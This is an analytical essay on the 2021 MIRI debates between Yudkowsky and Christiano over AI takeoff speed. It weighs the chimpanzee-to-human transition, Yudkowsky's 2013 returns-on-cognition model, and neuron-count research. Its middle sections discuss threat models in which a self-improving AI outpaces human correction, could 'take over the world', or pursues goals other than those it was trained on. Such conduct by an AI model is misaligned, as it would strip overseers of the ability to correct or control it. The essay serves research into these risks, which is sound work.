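# The chimpanzee-to-human transition as an argument about AI takeoff speed

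## The takeoff dispute and the 2021 conversations

Humans and chimpanzees descend from one population of apes that lived some six to eight million years ago. The two species still have much the same anatomy, including their brains, yet only humans build nuclear power plants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues from this contrast that a fairly small improvement to an AI system could make it enormously more capable, as a fairly small change in brain design did for our ancestors, and perhaps too quickly for anyone to react. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, doubts that the comparison shows this. He points out that natural selection did not reward apes for being good at science or engineering, whereas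 AI developers do reward their systems for being useful. He therefore expects AI systems' usefulness to climb fairly steadily, regardless of how abruptly human abilities emerged.

The two men argued the point in typed conversations in the autumn of 2021, which MIRI published over the following months. The dispute mattered in practice because if AI spends years being powerful but not yet dangerous, researchers can use those years to practise controlling it. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, one of the published logs, MIRI's Nate Soares suggested that much of AI researcher Richard Ngo's hope rested on such a period, but Yudkowsky mostly did not expect one.

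### What counts as fast

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes it as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

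Christiano instead uses an economic test from his blog essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 24 February 2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling arrives with no complete four-year doubling before it. When the two men talked, world output was growing at 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A slow takeoff therefore includes at least four years in which the economy grows around five times faster than it does now, before growth becomes explosive. In the fast case, as Christiano describes it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

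The four-to-one ratio is a judgment call. In the comments on a later log, Christiano said he had meant to set a threshold that nothing in the historical record had passed. A commenter replied that AI Impacts had found that one long-run series of world output passed that ratio twice, both times around the agricultural revolution. Christiano conceded the point, though he distrusted the ancient figures. Those early doublings took a very long time in any case. He compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

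"Slow" is a poor word for the takeoff Christiano expects. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that he compares it to the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Tom Davidson's model of a gradual takeoff also seems fast. As Scott Alexander summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Bostrom's scheme would count that as moderate. Christiano is not certain that takeoff will be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In the comments, Christiano himself gave 30%, with 10 to 20% for the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines.

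Christiano also likes to say that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI then has a large effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this holds only when counting backwards from the arrival of superintelligence. Counting forwards from today, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later. The objection seems fair, but it does not address the main disagreement. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says that disagreement is about the years before anyone builds powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with a human's breadth of ability). He thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then.

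Yudkowsky gives little weight to the economic test. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* he predicts ordinary growth of about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". One reason is that he expects the decisive system to be far more capable than anything already in wide use. The other is that he expects regulation to hold back most of what early AI could contribute. Companies can already design a vaccine in a day or manufacture houses cheaply, he says, but regulation stops them from turning that into growth. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the conversations later, rejects the argument about regulation. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* he goes through the US economy by sector and finds large areas, including manufacturing, warehousing and software, where current law leaves plenty of room for automation.

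A takeoff could therefore pass Christiano's test for "fast" in two ways. AI ability might jump, or it might rise smoothly while law and habit keep it out of the economy until they no longer can. Christiano accepted the second possibility, saying that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds. The comparison with apes bears only on the first, because the evolution of brains is not evidence about how quickly regulators will approve technologies such as driverless cars.

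Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky believes that AI will skip straight from useless to all-powerful. In *Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, they discuss "foom", slang for runaway self-improvement. Christiano said that an AI able to foom in two hours must come after one that would need two years, and Yudkowsky agreed at once. They differed on how much time would separate the two systems. Christiano guessed that the time needed to foom would halve each year or so. At that pace, the two-hour system would arrive about thirteen years after the two-year one, which would have finished fooming long before then. Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume that the gap was even two years. They dispute how steeply AI's abilities will rise, and in particular whether the rise will include a discontinuity, a jump far above the earlier trend.

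### The conversations

MIRI held the talks on Discord, a text-chat service, and Soares moderated the first one. According to the preface to the opening log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the transcripts are a complete record of several channels, with light corrections and a few additions. MIRI posted them on its blog and on three discussion sites: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum.

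Human evolution came up on 14 September 2021, after Ngo pressed Yudkowsky to name successful predictions from his theory of intelligent agents. Yudkowsky answered that anyone reasoning about general optimizers has only two major data points, natural selection and humans, and must either learn what they can from those or rely on unstated assumptions. Towards the end of the session, Ngo asked what he made of Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky spent that afternoon and evening typing out a reply, section by section, and Christiano then joined him for a debate that ran past midnight. The log contains Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the inference from apes to humans, along with long quotations from Christiano's essay. Christiano had published the essay three years earlier in answer to an older argument, which Yudkowsky associates with his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In the log,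 Yudkowsky restates that argument and attacks Christiano's answer.

The subject came up again the following week, in a discussion that included Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky said that we had already observed this kind of jumpiness in hominids, and that a critical last part of it came when they began to expand their own food supply. Shulman then introduced evidence on neuron counts across species. In the same log, Cotra recorded the clarification that Yudkowsky was not claiming a giant algorithmic innovation separates chimpanzees from humans. He placed the innovation earlier, somewhere between dinosaurs and some early primate or bird, and thought it allowed later brains to scale better.

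The most direct exchange took place on 4 November, in *Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence*. Yudkowsky asked whether the rise of humans, with one competitor winning everything, looked on the surface more like his picture of AI than Christiano's. Christiano agreed that it did on this point, but he denied that this was persuasive about who would hold power in a world with AI, because companies can pool money and staff on a scale that has no counterpart among species.

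| Transcript | Conversation | First posted |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Yudkowsky, on AI capability gains | 14 September 2021 | November 2021 |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, on "Takeoff Speeds" | 14–15 September 2021 | 22 November 2021 |
| Christiano and colleagues, on AI progress | 20–21 September 2021 | November 2021 |
| Shulman and Yudkowsky, on AI progress | 21–22 September 2021 | December 2021 |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, on AI predictions and human intelligence | 4 November 2021, with comments from 19 October to 27 November | February 2022 |

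MIRI calls these chat logs deliberately raw, and it would be a mistake to hold every line to the standard of a finished paper. Yudkowsky ended his commentary on the essay by saying that he no longer had the energy for calm arguments, and both men complained that they could not make sense of the other's model. When Ngo and Yudkowsky resume their discussion in a later log, Ngo asks how to proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be the wrong move to explain his model of the chimpanzee–human difference directly. Any reconstruction of that model therefore involves some guesswork.

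### The biology the argument needs

In natural selection, heritable traits spread when the organisms that carry them leave more surviving offspring than their rivals. Biologists call this reproductive success fitness. Whether a trait increases fitness depends on circumstances. A larger brain helps an animal that can find enough food to fuel it and can use the extra intelligence, but it may reduce the fitness of one that grazes all day. Fitness is evolution's selection target, the quantity that the process actually selects for. An AI project's selection target might be a test score or next quarter's revenue.

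Selection also has no foresight. A trait spreads because it is useful now, and a species cannot set aside resources for a design that will become useful in a million years. It also cannot copy a good design from an unrelated species. Yudkowsky stresses both limits in the November log. They matter for the comparison because they constrain AI developers less. Developers can invest based on a forecast, and they can copy a competitor's published method within weeks.

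Humans and chimpanzees descend from a last common ancestor. Living chimpanzees are only a stand-in for that ancestor, since their line has been evolving for just as long as ours. When Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech", he is giving a rough impression of how little had to change rather than a measurement. Biologists call any species on the human side of the split a hominin, though the speakers usually say "hominid". The intermediate hominins, including *Homo erectus*, are extinct, so a comparison between the two living species leaves out the intermediate steps.

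Whether the transition was sudden also depends on the timescale. The brain changed over millions of years, but farming, writing and science developed in roughly the last 10,000, a period Yudkowsky calls an eyeblink in evolutionary time.

### A separate argument about goals

Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk also use human evolution to make an argument about alignment. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet people use contraception and spend their lives on things that do nothing for their genes. By analogy, developers might train an AI system on one objective and end up with a system that pursues another. This argument compares what a process rewarded with what the resulting minds pursue, whereas the argument about speed compares the size of a design change with the size of the gain in ability.

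A fast takeoff and misalignment could each occur without the other. An AI might improve abruptly and keep exactly the goals its makers intended, or improve over several decades and acquire terrible ones. Christiano regards the danger from misaligned AI as almost unrelated to takeoff speed, except that a fast takeoff makes early preparation more useful. Yudkowsky ties the two more closely, because he thinks much of the threat comes from AI growing too strong, too quickly, for anyone to correct it. The last log in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), is about alignment and does little to settle the question of speed.

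It is important to distinguish the speed argument from the alignment argument because the same biological fact can weaken one and support the other. Selection rewarded one thing, and humans turned out to be remarkable at another. Christiano presses this mismatch as an objection to the speed argument, but a mismatch of this kind is central to the alignment argument.

Yudkowsky also rejects some of the lessons that people draw from human evolution. In the November conversation he volunteered that he does not think humans turning out reasonably kind gives us any reason to expect kindness from an AI. Christiano cared about when AI systems would begin to replace the people who design better machines. He was willing to use evolution as an analogy for that question and agreed that it was informative.

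## Yudkowsky's inference from human evolution

Yudkowsky made his argument from human evolution piecemeal during the 2021 conversations, while answering Christiano's essay, and he relied on a report he had written eight years earlier. The version below is a rough reconstruction from the September log.

1. A small change in brain design produced a huge change in achievement. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human "brain tech" but not even 10% of the human impact on the environment. He asks where one can find the primate that drives a car with only ten times a human's accident rate.
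2. Returns on cognitive investment were not falling steeply at the level of apes. These returns are the extra capability that comes from extra brain tissue, computation or design work. Yudkowsky only gestures at this step in the log, saying that his earlier report drew a lower bound on the curve from the historical record.
3. The gain was general. Brains selected for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans proved able to build a nuclear plant, which no ancestor had ever needed to do.
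4. These facts are about minds as such, so they hold for AI too. In Yudkowsky's words, there are places in the space of designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".
5. AI progress may therefore jump in the same way.

Each of these claims could be true while others are false, though people often treat them as one. Christiano, for example, does not dispute that a small change made a great difference, but he disputes the inference from that to AI. In a passage of his 2018 essay quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he says it should not surprise us if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at designing technology or doing science.

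A small change can have a huge effect even when returns are falling sharply. Suppose one lucky mutation gave our ancestors language, and each later improvement took ten times as long to find as the one before. The mutation would have transformed the species, but there would still be no reason to expect a second transformation. Returns could instead hold steady without any jump, if each extra gram of brain added about the same amount of ability for millions of years. A gain can also be confined to one ability. Bats evolved echolocation without getting better at unrelated tasks, and an AI system might similarly become superb at Go while its designers remained in charge of everything else.

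Yudkowsky's conclusion is also weaker than his tone suggests. He allows in the same log that people might first build something other than a humanlike mind, and that it might last for a few years. But he argues that the more general design remains possible, so somebody can still find it.

### From the Hanson debate to the 2013 report

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson expected AI to arrive much as farming and industry had. As Astral Codex Ten recounts his view, many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, building on earlier inventions, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways.

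In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sequel to that debate, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to recast the dispute as a question about rates of return. If an AI puts effort into improving itself, how much ability does it gain, and can it use that ability to improve itself further? He introduces the question with a nuclear pile. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first human-made chain reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had produced the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

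An AI's attempts at self-improvement might likewise fizzle out, grow at a pace people can follow, or run away. They fizzle out if each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, because an AI that invests work w then gets back only about log(w), and reinvesting that adds almost nothing. In the middle case, which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson, AI joins the world economy and gradually speeds up its growth. That growth would still become fast, since Hanson had predicted that the economy would end up doubling every month to every year.

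Hanson compared AI with earlier accelerations in growth. Yudkowsky complained that everyone in the debate picks a different set of past events and considers it the obvious one. He wanted theories about what causes growth, stated precisely enough that historical evidence could rule some of them out. The 2013 report uses human evolution as evidence of this kind, as data on how hard it is to improve a mind. That is more careful than simply arguing by analogy that AI will make a leap because apes did, and he has some right to complain when critics answer only the analogy.

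### What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument starts from the brain's energy use, which he puts at roughly 20% of the body's total. Energy that goes to the brain cannot go to the immune system, and selection favours whichever division leaves the most surviving offspring. If a little extra energy raised fitness more in the immune system than in the brain, individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would outbreed the rest until the advantage disappeared. In a species near equilibrium, the last unit of energy therefore adds about as much fitness in one organ as in another. If F is fitness, b is the energy used by the brain and r is the energy used by the rest of the body, the condition is ∂F/∂b = ∂F/∂r.

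If a mutation improves the brain's algorithms so that it can do the same work on 19% of the body's energy, the brain might shrink, freeing the saved energy for other uses. This happens when more thinking would bring little benefit. Someone whose rooms are already as bright as they like will spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Similarly, an animal that can already outwit the average deer may gain nothing from being smarter. The brain might also shrink because adding neurons no longer improves thinking very much, for instance if some essential part of thinking scales badly.

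Hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by Yudkowsky's figure. He infers that better algorithms had made further brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. The brain could grow this way only if extra tissue made thinking appreciably better and better thinking led to appreciably more offspring. If either effect had been weak, the brain should have shrunk.

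This is a good argument about the direction of the effect, but it provides almost no information about the size. Yudkowsky himself says that we learn "very little quantitatively" from brain growth about the returns on larger brains. An enlargement could have spread whether it raised the average number of surviving offspring by 1% or by 10%, and the skulls would look the same in either case. The number of offspring is also a poor measure of intelligence, since the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of the far end of human intelligence, had one child.

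The argument does rule out a theory that some sceptics about AI held, that steady gains in intelligence must require exponentially growing hardware. *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with a brain not much larger than an ape's, evolved into *Homo sapiens* through a modest increase in brain size, far less than a hundredfold, plus whatever improvements in wiring came with it.

The inference that algorithms improved seems shakier than the inference that large brains were worth the energy they used. By the same equilibrium reasoning, brains also grow when food becomes easier to get, because feeding them then takes less from the rest of the body. Yudkowsky himself said in 2021 that a critical part of the human story came when hominins began to expand their food supply. Brains can also grow because a new way of life makes the same intelligence more useful. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman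 cites claimed correlations between IQ and success at work of 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but more like 0.2 for simple, repetitive manual labour. He expects the benefit to be lower still for animals that lack hands or live by grazing. An ape with free hands could therefore have gained more from each extra neuron than an elephant could, even if the neurons worked equally well.

Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have today, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolutionary history. He considers difficult childbirth a possible limit, but also thinks it plausible that the returns to larger brains have levelled off. Farming, writing and science all came later, so the evidence from brain growth doesn't cover the most spectacular human achievements.

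### Whether improvements got harder to find

Brain size is an indirect guide to ability, so Yudkowsky also asks how quickly evolution produced improvements. He takes about 3.2 million years for the transition from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million for the transition from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that the markers are arbitrary. Still, nothing suggests that each step took ten times as long as the last.

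Yudkowsky argues that if it had, species that lagged behind should have had time to catch up with the leader, just as many species are poisonous and no single one dominates. Chimpanzees should have reached a crude protolanguage while hominins were struggling to get from protolanguage to full grammar. Instead, one species ended up far ahead of all the others. This is suggestive, but it assumes that chimpanzees were evolving in the same direction, and selection on a forest ape may never have favoured the first step.

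Yudkowsky uses a result from population genetics to answer the objection that selection on brains might have intensified enormously and so hidden the growing difficulty of improving them. A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, where N is the population's size. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or about 20,000 years for humans. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had raised fitness by less and less, evolution would soon have stopped accumulating them.

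This too is a bound on fitness, and Yudkowsky notes that fitness can exaggerate differences in intellect. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, even by a little, small differences in intellect lead to large differences in number of offspring. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no comparable advantage from being slightly better.

Yudkowsky makes another concession that conflicts with the popular version of his argument. As hominins came to rely on their intelligence, competition among them probably depended more on brains and less on other traits. If so, he says, we should mainly suspect that a large amount of selection with ordinary returns, rather than a little selection with extraordinary returns, produced the very large gap between ape and human minds. His 2013 claim that returns did not fall off therefore did not depend on the change in design having been small,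 and was in slight tension with that idea.

### From steady returns to a fast takeoff

The argument so far does not involve a jump, since Yudkowsky describes hominin brain growth as linear or moderately faster than linear. He derives the jump from feedback, because a self-improving AI would improve itself faster as it became more capable. Natural selection improved brains from the outside, at a pace that did not depend on how clever they were.

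A toy model shows the effect of the feedback. Let W be the total design effort put into a mind, and suppose its ability I is proportional to W, so I = aW. Under selection of constant strength, W and I both grow at a constant rate. If the mind does its own design work, W grows at the rate I, and ability grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/a units of time. If returns diminish so that I is the square root of W, ability grows only linearly, even with the same feedback.

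The model shows why Yudkowsky cares so much about whether hominins ran into diminishing returns. If they had, an explosion would be much less likely. But the constant a matters just as much, because it determines whether a doubling takes a day or a century, and brain growth does not establish its value. Yudkowsky expects a to be large mostly for other reasons. An AI can copy itself onto more hardware and rewrite its own code, which humans cannot do. He also thinks that human minds are badly designed by any reasonable standard, noting, for example, that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

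Yudkowsky needs some relation between what is hard for natural selection and what is hard for engineers. He proposes that problems are no harder for engineers than for evolution. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel because the intermediate forms are useless, but an engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it. By this reasoning, if evolution could get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* fairly quickly without foresight, engineers should manage it too.

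Yudkowsky acknowledges a gap in this inference. Engineers might find everything easier than evolution did, yet still take 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. He would be astonished by this, because humans share the vast majority of their neural architecture with chimpanzees, and engineers who had built that much should be able to add the little that remains.

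In a footnote, he says that if it did happen anyway, he would conclude that people had found some way to match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like an actual *Homo erectus*, as chess programs match human players without thinking like them. By 2021 he was describing AI in rather similar terms. In the September log, he says that GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, show a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", with a wider range of abilities than an animal at a similar stage of development while being stupider. The argument from cake to icing is much weaker for such systems, because nobody made them by building an ape's mind first.

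Our ancestors may simply have been lucky, since nobody is around to notice the planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky answers this objection with an analysis by Shulman and Bostrom. Imagine a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five very difficult locks. Nearly all fail. The few who succeed will have spent about as long, on average, on a lock that usually takes ten hours as on one that usually takes a hundred. Similarly, on a planet that happens to produce intelligent life, the improbable steps should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to humans are too short to plausibly be one of those steps. Any luck we needed probably came earlier, and the transition from apes to humans was about as easy as its speed suggests.

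Hominins may also have benefited from a change that can happen only once, such as becoming able to pass on knowledge. Yudkowsky is willing to believe that they crossed thresholds like this, but he is extremely sceptical that such a young species has already crossed all the big ones.

### How he answered Christiano in 2021

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument combined steady returns with feedback. By September 2021, in the commentary on Christiano's essay, he was using the human example more directly, as proof that a mind's abilities can leap while its design barely changes. He used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the same way, saying that it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go.

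Yudkowsky concedes a fair amount of Christiano's point that apes were never selected for usefulness. He agrees that neither humans nor chimpanzees were optimized for generality, that humans "just wandered into" it, and that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people deliberately aim for it.

Yudkowsky does not agree that smooth progress then becomes the natural expectation. He says Christiano gives a reason why the human case might not apply, then goes back to assuming smoothness without defending it. He thinks a proper reply would describe the curves that produced the human leap and show how they change when engineers do the work instead of evolution. He asks whether this is an unfair demand for rigour. It is a little unfair, since his own report bounded such a curve without supplying one. But he is right that finding a difference between two cases is not enough to predict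 what will happen in the second.

His main reply is that it does not matter what selection rewarded. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if many fields of activity opened to humans at once, a fairly small set of changes to an ape must be enough to open them. This would be true even if evolution had produced those changes while selecting for better throwing, because it is a fact about which minds are possible.

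The essay argues against the inference that because humans leapt ahead of chimpanzees, intelligence must be unlike other technologies and AI will leap as well. Yudkowsky holds only part of this view. Christiano considers the idea that understanding might suddenly "click" because everything in the world is connected. Yudkowsky replies that he instead believes in a core of overlapping abilities, which developed for tasks like making handaxes and dealing with rival apes but also turned out to work for building spaceships. When Christiano argues that AI will become universal (able, given time, to learn anything) while it is still weaker than a human, Yudkowsky calls this very plausible but denies that it implies slow progress. He also insists that his takeoff stories are examples of what nobody has ruled out, meant to show that an earlier system with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of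 the impact.

One counterexample is enough for that purpose, and human evolution is a reasonable one. Elsewhere in the commentary, though, he says that anyone who expects smooth progress is asking for "a specific miracle". This much stronger claim requires that AI developers will probably reach the general core before less general systems transform the economy. Human evolution shows that such a core exists, but not how soon people training neural networks will reach it. Yudkowsky grants that gradient descent, the standard method of training a network through many small corrections, somewhat favours the gradual path.

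### The pile of G

On 4 November Yudkowsky offered Christiano a different picture, in which brains manufacture a mysterious product called G. G can be turned into other things, but it takes a lot of G to make anything better than the competition does. A thousand years ago the fastest creatures on Earth were still cheetahs and falcons, because humans did not yet have enough G to build a faster vehicle.

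He then added an investor to the cheetah story, one who had the foresight that natural selection lacks and was free to copy rivals. This investor would study falcons or fund better muscles and tendons, and would see nothing worth copying in humans until very late. The story is meant to answer people who blame the sudden rise of humans on evolution's stupidity. Sensible investors might have missed it too, if general intelligence is unimpressive at every particular task until there is a lot of it. AI investors could make the same mistake, funding the equivalent of faster cheetahs while a small group works on the equivalent of hominins.

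Christiano doubted that small amounts of G are so useless. He thought human brains were better than other animals' brains at nearly everything, including moving a body around. If a human brain were put into an elephant's body and given time to practise, he would expect it to beat a real elephant without using tools. He admitted he did not know the zoology well and could change his mind. His larger objection was that the investor is watching for the wrong thing. Christiano wanted to know when AI starts to replace the people who design the robots, and nobody in the story plays that part.

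Yudkowsky said that if AI followed the human pattern exactly, it would become able to build more profitable robots about an hour before it could take over the world, but this was not his median estimate. The next day he summarised his view, saying that general intelligence has a central ingredient that starts working once enough pieces come together. Progress might then be slow by his standards at first, with people still pushing it along, before it begins to build on itself. This is milder than the September version and allows for a period in which the general system exists but is not yet overwhelming.

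Yudkowsky had put the argument in a more general form a month before the conversation about G, in an exchange with Ngo on 4 October. Ngo had come to think that the human leap depended partly on a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky replied that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth stretches, and that we imagine AI's history as smooth only because we do not know it yet. Ngo answered that people will fill in for whatever AI cannot do, which should reduce the effect of any threshold. Yudkowsky accepted something like this as a reason why AI would have little economic impact early on, but he still expected it to become powerful enough to bypass the human economy. This form of the argument does not depend on AI repeating anything that happened to apes, so it is harder to refute, but it is also much less informative about when a jump might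 come or how large it would be.

The versions also differ on what changed in the brain. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was almost certainly algorithmic, reasoning that evolution could have enlarged the brain much sooner if size alone had been enough. A week after his commentary on the essay, he placed the main algorithmic innovation far earlier, before there were apes, and said later brains benefited from it by growing. On the first account, the thing to watch for in AI is a new idea that suddenly makes a system more general, while on the second, the idea may already be in use and the leap could come from running it on a much larger scale.

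## How much changed between ape and human brains

Biologists can check both of Yudkowsky's accounts of what changed in the brain. If most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic, human brains should be wired differently from other primates' brains. If the main innovation came long before apes existed, a human brain should look more like an ape's brain with extra neurons. Either way, his argument requires the change to have been small. In his September 2021 conversation with Christiano and colleagues, he reasoned that there must be a way to get a human by "adding not too many genes onto a chimp".

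### Size and neuron counts

*The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) gives average weights of about 1,400 grams for a human brain and 390 for a chimpanzee's, a ratio of 3.6. Body weight differs proportionally much less, at roughly 70 kilograms for a human and 54 for an adult male chimpanzee.

The ratio for neurons is a little lower. Franchini and Pollard (2015), in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, compare about 86 billion neurons in a human brain with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's. The human figure comes from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify it and that the estimates run from 61 to 99 billion, which would put the ratio between 2.2 and 3.5.

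Total neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in one African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that humans depend on for language and planning, had only 5.6 billion.

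Cortical neurons are therefore the more useful comparison, but the counts vary widely. Researchers commonly use two methods. In stereology, they count cells under a microscope in a systematic sample of brain slices. With the isotropic fractionator, they break the tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that come from neurons, and count them in small samples. Pittella collects four studies of the human cortex. The two that used stereology found averages of 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and the two that used the fractionator found 16.3 and 10.2 billion. Pittella's figure for chimpanzees is 7.4 billion, from a single female. Humans might therefore have between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees.

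People also differ a great deal from one another. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report a range of 14.7 to 32 billion cortical neurons among 94 Danish adults. In the fractionator study with the lowest average, which covered 43 people, the lowest count was 7.2 billion, slightly below the one chimpanzee. Different teams did the counting, so this overlap is weak evidence. Still, one person can have half as many cortical neurons as another and both have human abilities. Walløe and colleagues also list a harbour porpoise with 15 billion, in a brain that weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's. A large number of cortical neurons therefore can't be sufficient for human abilities, though it may well be necessary.

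### The primate scaling rule

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compares neuron counts from 41 species of mammal. In most of them, a cortex with more neurons also has larger neurons, so its mass rises much faster than its neuron count. Cortical mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.69 in non-primates, but to the power of 1.09 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore makes the cortex about 49 times heavier in a non-primate and only about 12 times heavier in a primate. An elephant's cortex weighs 2.8 kilograms. If it grew by the non-primate rule until it had a human's 16 billion neurons, it would weigh about 17 kilograms, compared with 1.2 kilograms for the human cortex.

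The primates in the sample share this advantage, so it probably dates from early in primate history, tens of millions of years before humans. That fits Yudkowsky's later account rather well. An old change in how brains grow made extra neurons easier to add, and one branch of the primates eventually added a lot of them. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) sums up this research by describing the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, with about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

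The fit is looser than this suggests. Pittella notes that the primate rules predict 24 billion neurons for the human cortex, well above any average researchers have obtained by counting. The same rules predict 17 billion for *Homo erectus*, about the same as two of the four counts for living people. The 28 billion for chimpanzees can't be used to test the rule either, because it is an estimate rather than a count. Nor can rewiring be detected with a rule that relates mass to neuron number, since two brains could lie on the same line and work quite differently.

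### Wiring and slower development

Anatomists have found few parts of the human brain that other primates lack. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions of the cortex that people need for language, as present in other primates too. Human brains differ more in the size of their regions and the connections between them. Pittella describes the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres joining the two language areas, as well developed in humans but much less so in chimpanzees. The branches of neurons and the contacts between them also take up a larger share of Broca's area in humans. The association cortex, which combines information from several senses, has expanded as well, with some of the largest growth in regions that people use to direct attention and to work out what others are thinking.

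Human brains also do more of their growing after birth. Walløe and colleagues put a human newborn's brain at about 30% of its adult size, compared with 41% in chimpanzees and 65% in macaques. The human brain keeps developing for 15 years or more, which means far more of its wiring forms while the child is learning from other people.

Some of the rewiring may be a result of scaling, so it isn't necessarily evidence against the idea of a scaled-up primate brain. Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020), in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, argue that as a network grows, each part can connect directly to a smaller share of the others, and the network becomes sparser and more modular. In their comparison, the human cortex has about nine times the surface area of the macaque cortex but only about 1.4 times as many distinct areas, with more than 180 in each hemisphere against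 129. On their view, a small set of changes in gene regulation could have made the brain larger and slower to mature, and much of the new organization would have followed.

Changeux and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. Much of the evidence on human wiring comes from brain scans that trace fibres only indirectly, and from other animals. If they are right, a larger brain would partly rewire itself, which makes it hard to separate the human advantage into "hardware" and "algorithm". Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that the difference is almost certainly algorithmic would then be partly true, but for a reason that favours his later account.

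### What the genetic changes do

Several genes duplicated in our ancestors after the split from chimpanzees, and three of them, ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2, help to build the cortex. When experimenters add ARHGAP11B to mouse or marmoset embryos, the developing cortex produces more progenitors, the dividing cells that give rise to neurons. NOTCH2NL seems to keep progenitors dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. Changeux and colleagues also describe an experiment that gave rhesus monkeys the human version of MCPH1, a gene that helps to control brain size. The monkeys' neurons matured later, and the monkeys did better on tests of working memory.

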